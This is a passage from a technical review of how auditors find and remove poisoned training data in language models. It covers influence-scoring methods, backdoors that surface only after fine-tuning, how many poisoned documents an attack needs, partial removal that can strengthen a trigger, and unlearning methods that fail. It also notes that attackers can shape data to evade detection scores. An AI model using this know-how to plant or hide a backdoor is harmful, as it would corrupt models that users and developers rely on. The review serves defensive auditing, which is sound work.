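Yu and colleagues have a cleaner comparison, though it comes from their fine-tuning test on invented facts. When they scored documents by the dot product of gradients, counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of the right documents found from 1% to 30%. Also using the loss that removes the factor $1-p$ raised it to 100%. On another benchmark, however, counting only the top tokens changed the result by at most six percentage points, sometimes for the worse. The right number of tokens to count depends on how the evidence is spread through a document,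 which an auditor doesn't know in advance.

Redundancy also made the right documents harder to find in their experiments. As the number of documents about each fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to under 10%, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. An attacker who plants 250 documents would be using five times the largest number tested.

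Scaling gradients to equal length helped against badly fitted examples in small data sets, but in a corpus of mixed text it can also rank short fragments too highly. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts in models trained on an encyclopedia, 22% of the top ten sentences were fragments without a verb, such as a city name followed by a date. They attribute this to the scaling, because a single name makes up a large part of the gradient of a very short text. An auditor could reduce this problem by cutting the corpus into pieces of equal length before scoring it.

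### Documents the model sees only once

A fine-tuned model often trains on the same poison several times and learns it well, so the factor $1-p$ makes the poison's gradients tiny. In pretraining, the model may see a document only once and fit it less closely, which would leave a larger gradient to measure. This is especially likely for the gibberish attack of Souly and colleagues, because random tokens are unpredictable and $1-p$ stays close to 1 for them however long the model trains. If a fixed harmful answer were repeated in hundreds of documents, its gradients would shrink as the model learned it.

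A single pass also means that the model trains on each document only once, at a time the auditor can look up if the developer recorded the data order. She can use the saved checkpoints to find when the query loss fell, then score only the documents used in that period. If the loss fell within a tenth of the run and the poison is scattered evenly, she has 100 million documents to score, about 25 of them poisoned. The proportion of poisoned documents is the same as in the whole corpus, but the search takes a tenth of the computation.

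### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can make a backdoor's effect on the model's behavior stronger or weaker.

In the experiment by Xinyan Hu and colleagues, fine-tuning brought out the behaviour. The table shows results for their 4-billion-parameter model, trained once at each poison rate. They gave it 1,000 harmless tasks with the trigger added, let it try each one 32 times, and counted the tasks for which at least one attempt contained the harmful command.

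| Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After all later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The figure rose from 0.4% to 13.1% on average across three training runs at the highest rate. The model in the first row produced the command in about 1 in 10,000 individual attempts after pretraining and about 1 in 20 after fine-tuning on entirely clean data. Xinyan Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test.

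An auditor who tests the pretrained model might therefore see nothing wrong and have no bad output to trace. If she waits until fine-tuning has brought out the behaviour, she has an output to trace, but the poison is in the pretraining data. She could take the fine-tuned model's bad answer and compute its gradient on the pretrained model, since any text has a loss, even text the model would almost never write. Grosse and colleagues did this with answers from a fine-tuned assistant. They interpret the results as showing how an answer became part of the model's repertoire rather than why the assistant chose it. For a backdoor, much of the gradient might come from the unfamiliar chat format.

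She could also score the pretraining documents on the fine-tuned model, where the behaviour exists. But the clean fine-tuning examples also helped cause the behaviour, which would have stayed at 0.2% without them, so an accurate score would be positive for many of them. SOURCE can handle separate stages of training, but its tests covered only small models.

In other experiments, later training weakened the poison's effect. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. Xinyan Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the attack succeeding more often in larger models. But the first study measured an average preference between two names, which can fade even when a rare command, as measured in the second, still appears once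 in 32 tries.

Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. A backdoor could therefore be strong halfway through pretraining and weak at the end, so an auditor with a suspected trigger should test it on intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model.

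### How much poison a search would find

No published study seems to have planted poison in a full pretraining corpus and measured how much of it influence scores recover. The evidence comes from smaller data sets, fine-tuning, or tracing ordinary facts to their training data.

The results for ordinary facts are modest. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a test of EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. They also cite a study in which TrackStar did worse than a keyword ranking at finding text that states a given fact. *STRIDE* (2026) compared scores with the results of retraining four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, each on 256 subsets of the pretraining data. TracIn's average LDS was between 0.09 and 0.15, and LoGra was too slow to finish on the largest model.

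Planted poison may be easier to find than the source of a fact. Thousands of documents support a fact like the location of Paris, and a model can also guess it from indirect evidence, whereas it can learn a backdoor only from the poison. However, none of these tests required a false-positive rate as low as a few in ten million.

A public set of models could help settle the question. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained English and French language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. They deliberately added three kinds of harmless poison to the pretraining data, including made-up knowledge and trigger sequences that make the model switch languages. They released the models, data, code and hundreds of intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher could test a scoring method without pretraining anything. The researcher could mix the planted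 documents with a random sample of clean ones, score them all and count how many planted ones reach the top. The sample would have to be large, because at a false-positive rate of 2.5 in ten million, it takes 40 million clean documents to produce ten false alarms.

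## Removing the suspects and testing whether the poison is gone

After ranking the suspects, the auditor has to decide how many to delete, obtain a model that no longer depends on them, and check whether the trigger has stopped working. This last check matters more than recall, which she can't calculate because she doesn't know how many poisoned examples there were. Experiments with planted poison also show that an attack can survive the deletion of most of its examples, or stop working after a fifth of them are deleted.

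### Where to draw the line

Suppose that losing a clean example costs $C_c$ and leaving a poisoned one in the data costs $C_p$. An example that is poisoned with probability $\pi$ is then worth deleting if

$$\pi\, C_p > (1-\pi)\, C_c.$$

Whether to remove more examples depends on the share of poison among the *next* examples on the list, not on the precision of the whole list. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* gives figures for BART-Large, a summarisation model, when 10% of the training summaries had the opposite sentiment to their documents. The table converts these figures to a training set of 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned.

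| Deleted from the top | Poisoned | Clean | Poison left | Share of poison in the latest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 690 | 310 | 310 | 69% |
| 2,000 | 860 | 1,140 | 140 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 950 | 4,050 | 50 | 3% |
| 7,000 | 990 | 6,010 | 10 | 2% |

Deleting 5,000 examples instead of 2,000 removes 90 more poisoned examples and 2,910 more clean ones. This is worthwhile only if leaving in a poisoned example does more than 32 times as much harm as deleting a clean one.

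The rule assumes additivity, meaning that each poisoned example does separate harm, but a backdoor can violate this assumption. If these numbers were for a backdoor that needs 100 poisoned examples to work, deleting 2,000 examples would leave 140 poisoned ones and achieve almost nothing, while deleting 5,000 would leave 50 and end the attack.

Removing clean data along with the poison can make the retrained model less accurate. Wenjie Li and colleagues planted a patch in 858 larger photographs and traced it from one misclassified image. Plain EK-FAC scores and Delta-Influence both found at least 99% of the poison, and retraining without the flagged images brought attack success below 1% in both cases. But EK-FAC also flagged about 3,000 clean images, compared with about 900 for Delta-Influence. After retraining, the model classified 68.7% of ordinary test images correctly with EK-FAC and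 79.7% with Delta-Influence.

The auditor can avoid removing some clean data by reading the suspects first. A random 100 would be enough to estimate precision, the share of suspects that are poisoned. If 20 of the 100 are poisoned, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%. However, she would miss clean-label poison. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* replaces the reader with automatic checks, such as comparing a summary's sentiment with its document's. For BART-Large, 95% of the examples flagged by these checks were poisoned. The reported recall of 93% can't be a share of all the poison, because only 86% of it was among the 2,000 candidates. If it is a share of the poison among those candidates, the two stages together found 80% of all the poison.

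Without a reliable cut-off, the auditor can keep deleting suspects and retraining the model until the trigger stops working, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did.

### Testing the trigger again

The test should measure the behaviour users would see. An influence score usually concerns the loss on a query, which is only a proxy for that behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, computed exact effects for a logistic regression on pictures of clothing, so their results had no approximation error. The ranking of the training examples still changed considerably when they replaced the query loss with the model's raw output for the class.

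If the trigger produces the planted behaviour with probability $p$ on each attempt, the auditor needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the harmful command that Xinyan Hu and colleagues planted had an average success rate of 0.8% after pretraining and 8.7% after the first stage of fine-tuning. At the 0.8% rate, she would need about 375 attempts. She should also repeat the test after fine-tuning, which can make the behaviour more common.

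She also needs a comparison. Xinyan Hu and colleagues ran the same training without poison, and those models never produced the command at any stage. Another useful control is to delete as many random examples as there were suspects and retrain. If the trigger stops working in that model as well, the new seed or the smaller data set may have ended the attack, so she can't conclude that removing the suspects did.

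### When some of the poison remains

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when an auditor finds only part of the poison. They added a small white patch to 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images the wrong label. They then deleted a random share of the 500 and retrained. Retraining did not weaken the backdoor when they deleted less than 80% of the patched images, and deleting 80% was still not enough to remove it. Whenever retraining did not help, more than 100 patched images remained, which fits the finding that a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of examples.

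When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, each additional share of the mislabelled images they deleted improved the retrained model, unlike with the backdoor. A likely reason is that thousands of correctly labelled cats and dogs counteract the remaining errors, while no clean images contain the patch, so none counteract the backdoor.

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from an existing model, usually treats a model retrained without that data as the ideal result. Goel and colleagues point out that this standard fails when only some of the poison has been found, because the retrained model still learns the backdoor from the rest.

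Partial removal might even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model instructed to answer in German had written the lists for a user called Michael, and they contained no German words. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, 72% of the model's answers to prompts mentioning Michael were in German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when all were poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were.

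They explain this with a small regression. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so it's impossible to tell from the data which one causes the behaviour. Suppose the task is a feature of size 3, the trigger is a feature of size 1, and the output should be 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger, so the trigger contributes only 0.1 to the output. Adding clean examples of the task, with an output of 0, forces the task's weight to 0 and raises the trigger's contribution to 1.

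Clarke and colleagues added clean data instead of deleting poison, so they didn't test removal directly. In a web corpus, where poison is a tiny share of the text, deleting some of it should weaken the attack or leave it unchanged. But a small fine-tuning set from a single supplier could be mostly poison, and deleting half of that poison may make the trigger work better.

### Influence and membership in the poisoned set

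When Wenjie Li and colleagues retrained without the images that Delta-Influence had flagged, attack success fell below 5% in all six combinations of attack and dataset (CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100). With the next best methods, plain EK-FAC and activation clustering, it fell below 5% in three of the six. Activation clustering splits each class into groups by the network's internal activations and flags the smaller one.

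One of the six successes was the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, where the method had found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images. Wenjie Li and colleagues therefore also tried deleting the poisoned images it missed.

| Data | What they deleted | Share of the poison | Attack success after retraining | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Flagged images | 19.4% | 0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Missed poison | 80.6% | 100% | 92.2% |
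| CIFAR-100 | Flagged images | 62.4% | 0% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Missed poison | 37.6% | 100% | 72.8% |

Recall counts every missed poisoned image as a failure, even if the attacker's alteration to that image had no effect. The 403 missed images were not necessary for the attack on CIFAR-10. An influence score is supposed to find the examples that matter, and this result suggests it did so better than its recall of 19.4% indicates. But low recall is not always harmless, because the frequency trigger survived unless nearly all of its images were removed.

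Only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisoned, so the comparison is flawed because the first deletion, unlike the second, also removed about 2,800 clean images. Wenjie Li and colleagues credit the 97 poisoned images with nearly all of the effect, but they don't report deleting those 97 alone. Some of the clean images may have helped the attack, as the ordinary lists did for Clarke and colleagues. An accurate influence score should be positive for such images, so a false positive in poison detection isn't necessarily an error in the score.

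The model's bad output is a safer query for finding poisoned training examples than a poisoned example the auditor has already confirmed. Querying with a confirmed example worked on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it found only 8.4% of the Witches' Brew poison and left the attack fully effective.

### Retraining, continued training and unlearning

The auditor's list will contain clean examples, and the ways of acting on it differ in how much harm those do.

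| Method | What it does | Effect of a clean example on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains a new model on the remaining data | The new model lacks that example |
| Continued training | Trains the existing model further on the remaining data | Little, since the model has already learned from it |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the listed examples | The model gets worse at it and at similar examples |
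| Weight dampening | Shrinks weights that matter more for the listed examples than for the rest | It shrinks weights that ordinary predictions need |

Retraining and continued training both removed the poison and kept test accuracy high when they used Delta-Influence's lists of suspect images. SCRUB, which uses a form of gradient ascent, and selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which shrinks weights, also removed the poison but lowered accuracy because the lists included clean images.

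Unlike retraining, SSD removed the patch backdoor in the tests by Goel and colleagues when they had identified only 10% of the poison. A few weights were up to 800 times as important for the poisoned images as for the others, so 50 examples were enough to locate those weights. But SSD lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.9 percentage points, even though the list of images to remove contained no clean ones, and it did not reduce the confusion between cats and dogs. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41% with a version of SSD that is less sensitive to outliers.

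Continued training looks less dependable in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024), which tested eight unlearning methods, each with a complete list of the poison and up to 10% of the original training compute. None matched retraining across the attacks, either on an image classifier or on GPT-2. After an attack meant to lower overall accuracy, continued training raised test accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But it typically failed against attacks on specific targets, including Witches' Brew. Wenjie Li and colleagues had more success with continued training against Witches' Brew, but they used less poison and a different training procedure, and neither study identifies why the results differ.

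The spam filter shows how continued training can fail. Once the auditor has deleted the fifty planted emails, no remaining email contains the odd phrase, so the gradient for the phrase's weight is zero and only weight decay shrinks it. This is slow. With a penalty of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, 82% of the weight is left after 10,000 steps. A filter retrained from a weight of zero never learns the association. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose the same explanation for larger models, that poison moves the parameters in directions that clean gradients don't cover, but they tested it only on a linear regression.

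Pawelczyk and colleagues also show that a common test of unlearning gives false assurance. The test checks whether the loss on a deleted example still reveals that the model trained on it, and most of the methods did well. They then used a more sensitive test, for which they had added random noise to some training inputs before training and recorded it. If unlearning had removed the influence of those examples, the gradients of the model's loss with respect to the inputs would have been unrelated to the noise, but they were still related.

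### Results for language models

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* compared ways of repairing nine summarisation models, including Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-13B, when 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Recovery is the share of poisoned behaviour that disappeared.

| Method | Recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the detected examples | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Gradient ascent on the detected examples | 85.3% | 14 minutes |
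| Training separate models on parts of the data, then retraining the affected ones | 76.1% | 22 minutes |
| Pruning the most affected neurons | 70.0% | 8 minutes |

Gradient ascent and retraining both need the list of suspects, and computing the influence scores for it took another 14 minutes. Gradient ascent therefore saved four minutes in total and left about a seventh of the problem in place. It makes more sense for the larger models, where it took about 8 minutes and retraining took several hours. To limit the damage, the procedure stopped gradient ascent after 50 steps, or earlier if summary quality on clean data fell below 95% of its original level.

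These attacks had no trigger, so the results probably don't carry over to backdoors. Poison without a trigger competes with clean examples on every document, which may be why retraining recovered everything even though detection missed some of the poison. An attacker who knows which score the auditor uses may design data to evade it, and in one such test recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

Jiawei Li tested a trigger, the name "James Bond" in school mathematics problems. He deleted the 100 most suspicious problems, only 15 of which were poisoned, and retrained. The planted answer disappeared completely, even though about 60 of the roughly 75 poisoned problems (1% of the training set) remained. As with Witches' Brew, a few examples may have caused most of the effect. But the paper reports no comparison with deleting 100 random problems, so a change of random seed could also explain the result.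 Accuracy stayed the same, but this is weak reassurance because the model could solve only a few percent of the problems to begin with.

### When nobody can repeat the pretraining run

Retraining a summarisation model takes minutes, but repeating a large pretraining run may be too expensive. In that case, the auditor has three main options, each of which depends on an assumption she should test.

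She can train a smaller proxy model with and without the suspects. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model a tenth the size on a tenth of the text takes about a hundredth of the computation. In the run with the suspects, she should keep all of them and reduce only the other text, because the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. This test assumes that the small model learns the same behaviour as the large one from the same documents. That is reasonable for a trigger that produces gibberish, which worked at every size tested, but doubtful for more specific behaviours. A proxy can only confirm the suspects, and she still has to repair the large model.

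Alternatively, she can go back to a checkpoint and continue training without the suspects. This assumes that the checkpoint predates the model learning the behaviour and that she has found most of the poison that follows. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through the run, the model has already trained on about 100 of them by the 40% mark, which was too few for the gibberish attack to work. Restarting from there would take 60% of the original computation. A low query loss at the checkpoint would be a sign that she hasn't gone back far enough, but a high one wouldn't prove that the early documents had no effect.

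Unlearning on the final model takes the least compute, but it assumes that the listed examples represent the ones she missed and that the method removes the behaviour instead of hiding it. The results so far give little reason to rely on either assumption. If she knows the trigger, she can also train the model on prompts that contain it, paired with normal answers. In the spam filter, correctly labelled emails containing the odd phrase would provide the gradient that the other emails don't. This repairs only the triggers she knows about, so an unknown one could remain.

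Ordinary fine-tuning is not a substitute for any of these, because Xinyan Hu and colleagues could still measure their backdoor after three stages of fine-tuning. Their models almost never produced the harmful command on prompts without the trigger.
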